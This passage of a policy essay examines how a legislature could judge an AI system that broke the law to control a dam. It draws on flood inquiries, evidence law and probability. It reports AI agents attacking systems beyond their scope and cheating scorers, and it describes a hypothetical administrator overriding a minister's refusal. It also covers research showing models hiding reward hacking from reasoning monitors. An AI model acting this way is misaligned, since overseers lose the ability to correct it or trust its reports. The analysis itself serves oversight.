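| Anthropic on Mythos 5 | Established | Open: the model could recognise signs of the real internet, but may not have done so at the time | To complete the exercise; no sign of any wider goal |
| Anthropic on Opus 4.7 | Established | It recognised the company as real and assumed it had permission | To complete the exercise |
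| UK AISI, August report | Established: 19 actions in 10 runs | Left open | To complete the exercise |
| Wijk and colleagues on OpenAI's agents | Established in outline for 7 to 13 July, with some records missing or falsified | Many wrote that the attack was out of scope | To learn how to cheat the scorer, judging by traces and messages |

Even the findings about what the models did needed some correction. A day after publishing its September assessment, Anthropic changed its account of how long the harmful software had stayed online, and said its research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several. Errors of this kind could be checked because outsiders such as GitHub and Hugging Face held their own records of what had happened to them, but no outsider had a record of what the models knew.

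Investigators could most easily establish what a model knew when its own words counted against it. OpenAI's agents wrote that they were breaking the rules, and Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real. Knowledge was hardest to establish when the model's words were an excuse, as with Mythos 5. In that case, two well-equipped organisations worked for several months and produced a strong case for bias but no proof of knowledge.

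### How an official's emergency act differs

Investigators could identify the agents' purposes with little difficulty because every agent had been set a task and was trying to complete it or get credit for it. None of them claimed to be saving anyone. Mythos 5's excuse was that its targets were not real, a factual claim that researchers could check against the information the model had. The reservoir system's defence is that breaking the law was necessary, but it could have had every fact right and still have acted to protect the dam rather than people. To test that, engineers would have to change who or what was in danger, as in the replays with the town evacuated.

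The setting was also different. The testers told the models to hack and had switched off some safeguards, and Anthropic's instructions did not say which systems were in scope. An AI administrator would have a statute setting out its powers, so it would have less excuse for misunderstanding their limits. But the worst result of obeying the rules in these exercises would have been a failed test, and an investigator could condemn the attacks without weighing them against any good they did. The reservoir inquiry would have to weigh two deaths against the lives the system may have saved.

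An emergency would also leave much less evidence. The Mythos 5 incident involved 1,881 actions, which gave researchers hundreds of places to compare the model's words with the evidence and to insert questions. The reservoir system acted for 70 minutes, making two telephone calls and issuing one gate command. Engineers could generate as many replays as they liked but would have only a few real statements and decisions from that night to compare them with.

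## Estimating what would have happened under the law

Replays can show what an AI administrator would have done if the minister had answered or the town had been empty, but not what would have happened to the valley if the AI had obeyed the law. The ratifying body also needs an estimate of that outcome to tell how much good the illegal act did.

An analyst first establishes what information was available when the system acted. In the hypothetical reservoir case, that is everything that had arrived by 02:10. The analyst then chooses a lawful course to compare with what the system did and models both under the same set of scenarios for that night. The scenarios vary in what nobody could know at 02:10, such as how much more rain would fall. Finally, the analyst reports how far the estimate could be wrong.

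Suppose the analyst simulates 10,000 nights. The dam fails on 2,000 of them if the gates stay shut, on 100 if they open at 02:40, and on none if they open at 02:10. The half-hour delay therefore adds one percentage point to the risk of failure, give or take 0.2 points for chance variation between simulations. That margin does not cover mistakes in the model. If the dam is weaker than the engineers believe, the failure counts will be too low, and simulating more nights will not correct them.

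### Which lawful course to compare

If the only lawful course was to keep the gates shut, obeying the law would have led to 100 expected deaths (20% of 500). The release killed two people, so the act saved about 98 lives. But if the deputy would have signed the order in time for a release at 02:40, the act saved only about five lives compared with waiting. Waiting would have added one percentage point of risk, or five expected deaths downstream, and the same two people would probably have died in the relief area.

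| Lawful course | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the 02:10 release |
|---|---|---|
| Gates stay shut all night | 100 | 98 |
| Deputy signs, gates open at 02:40 | 7 | 5 |
| Deputy signs, staff clear the relief area, gates open at 02:40 | 5 | 3 |
| System calls a deputy who is equally likely to sign or refuse | 53.5 | 51.5 |

The table uses the two actual deaths as the expected number of deaths from a release, an assumption the ratifying body would have to check. The last row assumes that the gates stay shut if the deputy refuses.

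The system's defenders will prefer the first row, and its critics the second or third. The body should choose the row that matches what a law-abiding system would have done with the same information. A contact list with the deputy's number on it supports one of the lower rows. A roster showing the deputy on a flight until 04:00 moves the estimate back towards 98. If someone was available to sign, that may already defeat the plea that no lawful alternative existed, but the size of the saving still matters to a parliament deciding how severely to condemn the act.

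The body should judge the decision on the forecast available at 02:10 and use later information, such as the actual rainfall, to work out what the decision caused. If the rain stopped at 03:00 and engineers later establish that the dam would have held, the release saved nobody, though it could still have been the right decision on the 20% forecast.

### Deaths averted by European lockdowns

The same difficulty affects a much larger estimate. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), by Seth Flaxman and colleagues, inferred infections in 11 countries from recorded deaths. It estimated that lockdowns and other restrictions had averted about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million.

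In Flaxman and colleagues' comparison case, the virus keeps spreading as fast as it did at the start, slowed only by growing immunity, and nobody stays at home voluntarily as deaths mount. They acknowledged that people would have changed their behaviour without any government order, so the comparison overstates the deaths. The published range does not allow for this, because it covers only the uncertainty within the model.

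Kristian Soltesz and colleagues (2020) reran the original code and accepted that the restrictions had slowed the virus, but concluded that nobody could reliably measure the effect of each one from these data. Vincent Chin and colleagues (2021) compared the model with another from the same university that used data on people's movements. In the second model, lockdowns had little or no effect, because transmission had already fallen a long way before they began. But lockdowns work partly by reducing movement, so a model that explains the fall in transmission by reduced movement can hide the effect of the order.

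A ministry defending an emergency act could honestly quote an estimate like the 3.1 million figure, with a similarly narrow range. The body should ask what people would have done to protect themselves under the lawful course. In the reservoir case, some of the 500 might have left home when they saw the river rising.

### The Wivenhoe log and the report written afterwards

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, Australia, stores drinking water and holds back floods. In January 2011, four engineers controlled its gates under a manual with four strategies. W1 was for keeping low rural bridges open, W2 was a transition, W3 gave priority to protecting urban areas, and W4 gave priority to protecting the dam. Extreme rain filled the reservoir, and on 11 January the engineers released very large amounts of water to protect the dam. The river flooded many homes and businesses. Nobody argued that the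 engineers had broken the law to save lives, so the case is useful mainly for its methods.

On 2 March the dam's owner, Seqwater, published an official report stating that the engineers had moved from W1 straight to W3 at 08:00 on 8 January, when the lake passed 68.5 metres. The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry relied on this account in its interim report. In January 2012 a newspaper pointed to documents that contradicted the account, and the inquiry held ten more days of hearings. *Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material provided* (Jerrard, 2012) sets out what the inquiry found.

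W3 does not appear in any of the logs or situation reports written at the time. An entry for 15:30 on 9 January put the operation at "the top end of W1 and the bottom end of W2". The inquiry concluded that the move to W3 came at about 19:00 that evening, 35 hours later than the time given in the official report. Three summaries that the engineers helped prepare within days of the flood gave three more versions of the timing.

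The gate settings at Wivenhoe could not show whether the operators were using W1 or W3. Until the morning of 10 January, releases stayed below 1,900 cubic metres per second, which both allowed, and the inquiry called the release rates "intractably neutral". The gate command in the reservoir log likewise does not show the system's purpose. At Wivenhoe, short notes that people wrote before they knew how the flood would end exposed the problem.

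John Tibaldi, the engineer who drafted most of the official report, began by assuming that everyone had followed the manual, then worked out which strategies they must have used. The draft of 24 January 2011 included strategy W2, but a week later W2 had been removed. The inquiry found the finished report misleading and referred three of the engineers to the Crime and Misconduct Commission, Queensland's anti-corruption body.

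Jerrard, who advised that commission, saw no evidence of an offence and blamed the manual. The manual's flowchart directed the engineers to W2 in the conditions of 8 January. But its definition of W2, four pages later, would have required them to cut releases to between 80 and 153 cubic metres per second, when they were releasing more than 900 and the lake was still rising. Engineers who read different pages could honestly have named different strategies. The Crime and Misconduct Commission cleared them.

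That is a fair answer to the charge of dishonesty, but it does not make the official report a reliable account of the decisions. Jerrard also thought the engineers had paid little or no attention to strategy numbers that weekend and reconstructed an orderly sequence later. An operator's report on an AI administrator could go wrong in the same way, especially if a language model drafts it from the log and a copy of the statute. The flood inquiry recommended that dam operators record their reasons for key decisions, including changes of strategy. A reasoning trace would partly meet that recommendation.

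### Competing flood models

The inquiry also wanted to know whether different releases would have reduced the flooding. Seqwater had commissioned a computer model of the river, and the inquiry asked independent engineers to check it. Babister, Gray and Hardwick Jones (2011), in *Review of Hydraulic Modelling*, found significant problems in the first version. The modellers corrected it within two weeks, and the new version matched recorded river levels at three gauges, but nobody had yet shown that it could reproduce other floods.

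Babister and colleagues used the corrected model to test alternatives. Releasing as much as W3 allowed would have lowered the peak by 0.7 metres at Moggill, a suburb upstream of the city centre, and by 0.3 metres in central Brisbane. Moving to W4 16 hours earlier could have lowered the peak at Moggill by 0.3 metres or raised it by 0.4, depending on how fast the gates opened. The most effective option would have required far better knowledge of the coming flood than anyone had. The reviewers believed the engineers had come close to the best result possible with their information and manual.

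The Supreme Court of New South Wales at first reached a different conclusion in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), a class action on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. The claimants' expert, Ronald Christensen, presented ten simulations of how the engineers could have run the dam. The claimants accepted that they had to prove a competent engineer would have acted that way, not just that one could have. The judge accepted three of the simulations. To decide what the engineers' negligence had caused, he used Simulation C, in which releases continued from 2 January.

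A separate model by the mathematician Mustafa Altinakar converted those releases into water depths for ten-metre squares of land. Under Simulation C, the lead claimant's sports shop would have stayed dry. The defendants called the model wholly unreliable, but the one expert who responded to it raised only limited objections and described it as "pretty impressive". He also said a better model existed, which no party put in evidence. The judge weighed Altinakar's depths with the other evidence about each property.

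Ford and Gardner (2021), in *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*, report the flows that the courts compared. The flow at Moggill peaked at about 10,700 cubic metres per second. It would have peaked at about 5,800 if the dam had released nothing, and at about 8,300 if the engineers had taken the best course open to them with the information they had. The manual treated anything above 4,000 as damaging, so Brisbane would have flooded in every case. The engineers added about 4,900 to the peak compared with releasing nothing, and about 2,400 compared with the best realistic course. The appeal judges noted that only owners whose property flooded because the flow exceeded 8,300 could have recovered their losses.

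The State of Queensland and SunWater, a contractor, agreed to pay A$440 million to settle their share, according to Lawyerly. Seqwater appealed and won in September 2021. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* explains that the Court of Appeal applied a more lenient standard, under which a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could have considered it reasonable. The appeal judges also read the manual differently. The trial judge had predicted lake levels as if the gates would stay shut, which pushed the engineers towards the higher strategies, but the appeal judges held that predictions should include planned releases. InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in April 2022.

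Maurice Blackburn, the claimants' law firm, notes that the appeal judges found no negligence in stopping releases on 2 January but still rejected Seqwater's attacks on Simulation C. A better flood model therefore did not decide the appeal. Much of the disagreement between the 2011 reviewers and the trial judge was also about information. The reviewers thought the better courses needed knowledge that the engineers lacked, while the judge held that the manual obliged them to act on four-day rainfall forecasts. Because two models may simulate the river in the same way but assume different knowledge, a ratifying body should make each modeller list, hour by hour, what the simulated decision-maker knows.

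### Judging after the outcome is known

Seqwater and the other defendants accused Christensen of designing the simulations with the actual flood in mind. The judge at first strongly suspected that this had happened subconsciously, but lost that suspicion over 22 days of cross-examination. The suspicion was reasonable, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

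Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested for hindsight bias with an invented flood in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Another group read parallel evidence as a trial, after a flood had occurred, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A third group received instructions meant to counter the bias, but these made no significant difference. Telling members of a parliament to ignore the outcome is unlikely to work much better.

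In the reservoir case, hindsight could make the danger in the relief area look obvious because of the two deaths. It could also make the danger to the town look exaggerated because the dam survived, although it did so with its gates open. One remedy is to give experts the record up to 02:10, with names and places disguised, and ask them to estimate the chance of failure and the likely deaths from a release before they learn what happened. This would be difficult after a famous disaster, which an expert on dams would probably recognise.

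### When the AI supplied the forecast

An operator might let the same AI administrator forecast floods and control the gates. The operator would then use the AI's forecast both to justify opening the gates and to estimate what would have happened if they had stayed shut. Suppose the true risk of the dam failing with the gates shut was 4%, but the AI's model put it at 20%. Opening the gates would have saved 18 expected lives, but the operator would report 98. The dam's survival would not reveal the mistake, because once the gates were opened, no one could see whether the dam would have failed with them shut.

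The body should have at least two outside teams run their own models on the inputs in the log. The log must therefore include the original rainfall, river gauge and lake level readings and the gate positions, because the teams could not recalculate anything from the AI's finished forecast alone. As with replays, the teams should fix their methods in advance. They should also test their models on earlier floods, which had not yet been done for the Wivenhoe model when the inquiry used it. Engineers should also examine the AI's past forecasts. One night cannot show whether its 20% estimate was right, and dams fail too rarely to provide a useful record, but the AI will have predicted river levels many times, and engineers can count how often the river reached them.

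Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same weather service. At Wivenhoe, the official report found that five successive one-day rainfall forecasts were far too low, and every model that used them would have inherited the error. If the outside teams put the risk of failure at between 5% and 20%, the release saved 23 to 98 expected lives compared with keeping the gates shut. The comparison with a release at 02:40 depends on the extra risk from half an hour's delay, which the teams have to estimate separately.

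## Reaching a verdict on incomplete evidence

When the ratifying body in the invented reservoir case has to vote at the end of its inquiry, it may have reliable telephone records, a wide range of estimates for the lives saved, and a trace and a set of replays that support different explanations of why the system acted. One way to combine such unequal evidence is to ask how much more likely each item would be if a claim were true than if the claim were false.

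### One claim, two pieces of evidence

In a hypothetical case, the body starts by assigning a 50% probability to the claim that the system opened the gates because it believed no lawful route was left. This figure and the ones that follow are invented.

The administrator wrote in its trace that no lawful option was left. A system that acted for that reason would nearly always write this, say with a probability of 0.95. A system that acted for another reason might well write the same thing, because it is the legally recognised excuse, so the body puts that probability at 0.70. Dividing 0.95 by 0.70 gives 1.36. The odds that the administrator acted for the stated reason therefore rise from even to 1.36 to 1, a probability of about 58%.

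In the replays, the system usually opened the gates even when the minister refused. The body puts the probability of that result at 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.60 if it is false. The odds that the claim is true fall to 1.36 × 0.10/0.60, or 0.23 to 1, which is a probability of about 18%.

The claim appears explicitly in the trace, but the trace raises its probability by only 8 percentage points, while the replays lower it by 40. The 18% is the probability that the claim is true, not that the system acted well, since one rival explanation is that the system would have saved the 500 people whatever the minister said.

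All of these figures are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. A body that began at 80% would end just under half, and one that began at 20% would end at about 5%. The 0.10 is also a guess. The minister's refusal came in an invented telephone call, and even a system that normally respects refusals might have ignored one that looked like a test. If the body raised the 0.10 to 0.30 for that reason, the result would be 40%.

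Multiplying is valid only if each item of evidence adds something new. If the trace repeated ten times that no lawful option was left, and an analyst counted each repetition separately, the trace alone would raise the claim's probability from 50% to 95%. In *People v. Collins* (1968), California prosecutors multiplied guessed probabilities for the features of a couple seen near a robbery, including a beard, a moustache and a yellow car, and put the chance of a couple having them all at one in 12 million. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction, partly because the prosecutors had not shown where the figures came from or that the features were independent.

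The arithmetic still helps members find out what they disagree about. They should write down their own figures before they see the replay results, then check which changes to those figures would reverse the verdict. If the verdict depends on whether the 0.10 should have been 0.30, the body should commission better replays and should not present the 18% in its report as a measurement.

### Who has to prove what

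Whether 58% is enough depends on the standard of proof. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. A body that had only the trace would accept the system's reason under that standard, but not under one closer to the certainty a criminal court requires.

The burden of proof matters most when the standard of proof is high. Suppose the reason is 40% likely to be true and the body requires 75% certainty. If the operator has to prove the reason, the body rejects it. If the families have to disprove it, the body accepts it on the same evidence, because the reason is only 60% likely to be false.

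The operator seems the right party to bear the burden of proof, because it is asking for an exception to the law, holds the log, and can rerun the model, which the families cannot do. But motive is hard to prove. If the standard were very high, no operator would meet it, and governments might stop admitting that their systems had broken the law. The ordinary civil standard is a reasonable compromise for proving that the stated reason was the real one.

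An accusation that officials hid or destroyed evidence is different, because it could end careers. The International Court of Justice dealt with both problems in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed dozens of sailors. Britain alleged that Albania had colluded in laying the mines. According to IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), the court found this unproved because such a serious charge required more certainty than the evidence provided.

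Britain also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines. The court held that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof. But because such control can make direct proof impossible, the court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". It found that Albania had known, since Albania watched the strait closely and its lookouts would have seen the minelaying. By the same reasoning, the ministry would not have to prove its innocence, but where it alone held the log, the families at the reservoir could rely on telephone bills and river gauges.

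### When a missing record counts against its keeper

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. It applies when a party loses information it should have preserved for a current or expected lawsuit, because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before presuming that it was unfavourable to that party (an adverse inference), or telling a jury that it may or must presume so.

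The intent requirement dates from December 2015. The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that several federal appeals courts had previously accepted negligence as sufficient, and that the change did not affect the law on physical evidence. The drafters wanted a single national standard, according to *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024). In *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, the judge noted that even gross negligence does not meet the requirement. Judges do have milder options. In a dispute over lost text messages described in Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, the judge let both sides argue to the jury about what the loss implied, without directing it to presume anything.

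The drafters reasoned that a careless loss is no evidence of what the record contained. That is roughly right, but the ratifying body usually won't know whether a loss was careless. Suppose accidents destroy 10% of logs like the reservoir's, and operators delete 20% of the damaging logs that survive but no harmless ones. A damaging log then goes missing 28% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the body initially considered the two equally likely, the missing log raises the probability that it was damaging to 74%. But if the storm was bad enough to destroy 80% of logs, a damaging log goes missing 84% of the time and a harmless one 80%, so the probability rises only to 51%. The body should therefore establish how likely an innocent loss was before it draws any conclusion from a missing log.

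An inquiry also has to be careful about what it infers from a missing log. If the ministry deleted the log, it may have wanted to hide why the minister did not answer the phone. The deletion is evidence of what the ministry feared, which may have nothing to do with the system's motive. It also should not count against the company that built the model, unless the company helped delete the log.

Rule 37(e) has two gaps that would matter at the reservoir. It covers records that a party lost but not records that nobody made, so an operator that never saved the text sent to the model would escape it. The duty to preserve also begins only when a lawsuit is anticipated. A legislature could close both gaps by requiring the operator to record and keep specified material from the day the system starts work. It could also count a negligent loss against the operator because the operator had accepted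 that risk in advance, without inferring what the log contained.

### No record, no ratification

A legislature might go further and refuse to ratify any act of an AI administrator that left no usable record. This rule would fit Gross's model, which already makes openness a condition of ratification, because records are almost the only means an AI system has of being open. An operator that knew the rule would pay for a second recorder and would gain nothing by deleting a log. The rule would also stop parliament from ratifying an unrecorded act out of gratitude, since it is hard to vote against a machine that has apparently saved a town.

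The strongest case against requiring a record for approval is an emergency that itself destroys the record. If the flood destroyed the control room, the rule would deny approval for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct, and this would happen most often in the worst disasters. Gauges, telephone records and the deputy's evidence might still establish the outward facts. Congress approved Lincoln's enlargement of the army without any record of his private deliberations. The rule would also let anyone able to wreck the recorder block approval, including a company that wanted the ministry to take the blame.

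A presumption against ratification would keep most of the benefit. To rebut it, the operator would have to show that it had installed a recorder fit to survive a foreseeable flood, that this flood destroyed it anyway, and that other evidence establishes the danger and the lack of alternatives. The body could then ratify the act without accepting any account of the motive. If the operator had never installed such a recorder, the body would not ratify the act. That would be hard on a district that could not afford one, but such a district should not have put an AI system in charge of its dam.

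### Separate votes on separate questions

The body can vote separately on each question and set a standard for each. A single vote to approve or condemn would force it to treat good and bad evidence alike. The table shows how separate votes might work in the invented reservoir case.

| Question | Reasonable standard | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was opening the gates justified? | More likely than not, on the outward facts | Yes if nobody with authority was in reach, doubtful if the deputy was |
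| Did the system act because no lawful route was left? | The operator must show that this is more likely than not | No, at about 18% |
| Should the state compensate the families? | Proof that the release caused the deaths | Yes, whatever the other answers |
| Should the system keep its powers? | The operator must show that it is safe to leave in charge | Not in full, because it usually overrode a refusal in the replays |
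| Did an official conceal evidence? | Strong proof against a named person | No finding without it |

Approving the act but not the reason is often the most accurate verdict the body can give. The resolution could state that the 20% forecast justified the release, and that parliament makes no finding that the system lacked a lawful alternative. The wording matters because the company will quote the resolution to its next customer. The body cannot separate the act from the reason where the law makes purpose part of the defence.

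Compensation should not wait until the argument about motive is settled. The release harmed the two people in the relief area while protecting everyone else, even if it was the right decision. McCardle thinks victims are owed a public finding about the wrong done to them. A payment does not give the families that finding, so the body should also publish what it established.

Withdrawing a system's powers needs less proof than condemning anyone. Suppose that running the dam with human staff would lead to one more expected death a year than a sound system would, because people respond more slowly, and that a system that secretly put the dam first would lead to four more. Withdrawal then saves lives on average once the probability of the secret preference passes 25%. The body could also narrow the powers, for example by letting the system open the gates only a fifth of the way on its own authority.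 It might also fit a lock that engages when a minister refuses permission, so that obedience no longer depends on the software's motives.

Deferring the verdict makes sense if better evidence is on its way, such as replays that engineers have not finished, but it is dangerous without a deadline. In Gross's model, officials remain exposed to punishment until someone ratifies their acts, so they have a reason to want a decision. Software has no such reason, and its operator may be happy to wait until the public loses interest. A body that defers should therefore name a date, order everyone to preserve the model and the records, make interim payments, and suspend the disputed power in the meantime, though suspension is also risky if the flood season isn't over.

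Separate votes can become a way to avoid blame. A government with a comfortable majority could praise the rescue, pay the families and adjust the software without holding anyone responsible for the missing call to the deputy. One remedy is to add a vote on the people who designed, bought and supervised the system.

### How verdicts change later traces

Developers will read parliament's verdict, and if it approves acts when the trace is largely about human lives and condemns them when the trace refers to repair bills, they will have a commercial reason to supply the approved kind of trace. They could train a model to write it, or test several versions of a model and sell the one whose traces read best. Taylor and colleagues rank written reasoning among the most compelling evidence for getting decision-makers to act, so a trace that reads well is worth money whether or not the conduct behind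 it was good.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the scoring process had access to the model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open talk of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scorer, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that exposing the reasoning caused the decline.

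A reader who judged this model by its traces would have thought it was improving. Suppose the reader started at even odds that the model had taken a shortcut, and the trace mentioned none. If a model that took no shortcut would never mention one, the lack of a mention would have lowered the probability of a shortcut to 10% at the start of training but only to 27% at the end. The traces still had some value as evidence at the end, because they mentioned almost two-thirds of the model's shortcuts. But this was one small run, and nobody knows what would have happened in a longer one.

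The finding fits earlier work. OpenAI warned in 2025 that strongly supervising a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found the same near-zero suspicion scores in training runs with little cheating and in runs that were almost entirely cheating. They concluded that developers need a separate check on behaviour.

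A ratifying body that judges an AI by its reasoning traces puts pressure on developers to train how those traces look, even if it never speaks to a developer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, considers whether developers should show traces to users. It declines to recommend this, because visible traces could create strong pressure to train the reasoning to "look safe" and avoid legal and reputational trouble. A public inquiry into two deaths would create more of that pressure than ordinary users would.

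### Judging on traces but never training on them

A government could write a contract that lets a ratifying body judge an AI administrator on its reasoning traces but forbids anyone from training a model based on how its traces read. Following that rule would be harder than writing it, because companies that tried to follow such a rule have broken it by accident.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two other models, and a separate, smaller error had occurred earlier. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the scorer received would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, since 100 samples would miss an error present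 in 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 attempts. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also suggests an automatic test in which engineers change only the reasoning in a sample and check whether the score changes.

OpenAI made a similar mistake, found it with an automated search, and saw no clear damage to its models' traces. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, but points out that OpenAI's measurements could have missed a narrow effect, such as a model learning to leave out rare admissions of bad aims. The review considers this unlikely, at perhaps 3%, but adds that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing what to report. A ratifying body that relies on a provider's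 assurance about its own training should likewise suspect that the provider chose what to report.

Even perfect compliance would not fully protect the traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the ICLR machine learning conference, shows that training only on a model's final answers can also make its reasoning look safer. A model that learns to give safe-looking answers may generalise the habit to its trace. Because a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, rewarding the answer also rewards the trace. At the reservoir, a developer that trained the system to send the minister reassuring messages could get reassuring traces too. The paper offers two methods that reduce the problem. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental training, since a model can pick up unreliable reasoning by learning from the outputs of an earlier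 one.

Withdrawing AI administrators because of what their traces show can make later traces less useful as evidence, even if no system is trained on its traces. Suppose governments run 100 AI administrators, 20 of which would flood farmland just to save a dam, and half of those 20 write this in their traces. If parliaments withdraw those ten, conduct improves, because only ten of the remaining 90 would flood the farmland. But none of those ten writes this in its traces, and if developers build the next generation from the remaining 90, inspectors who rely on traces may find nothing to report.

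A ratifying body can hardly ignore an admission once it has read it, but it can use the admission as a lead and base the withdrawal on what the system does in replays. It should also order the same replays for systems whose traces look innocent. Otherwise, leaving incriminating reasoning out of a trace will still be an advantage. Under that policy, a developer that wanted to keep its contracts would have to change how its system behaves when a minister refuses, because making the stated reasons sound better would not help.

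Korbak and colleagues give a reason not to make the ban absolute. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that some direct training of reasoning could make models substantially safer, and they would let developers accept slightly less readable traces in return for a large improvement. After a flood in which the system had ignored the deputy, a developer might reasonably want to train its model to consider every authorised signatory. It could usually do so by rewarding the call to the deputy, without training on the reasoning. If the developer did train on the reasoning, the government should require it to disclose this before the system goes back into service at the dam, and later inquiries should give that system's traces less weight.

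A government can enforce the rule only if it can see how the provider trains its models. The contract would have to let independent auditors inspect what the scorers receive, run the alteration test themselves, and examine how the provider chooses between candidate versions as well as how it trains them. A large country might obtain those terms, but a regional flood authority that rents a general-purpose model from a foreign company probably could not. Its inquiries would then have to treat every favourable sentence in the trace as a possible product of training.
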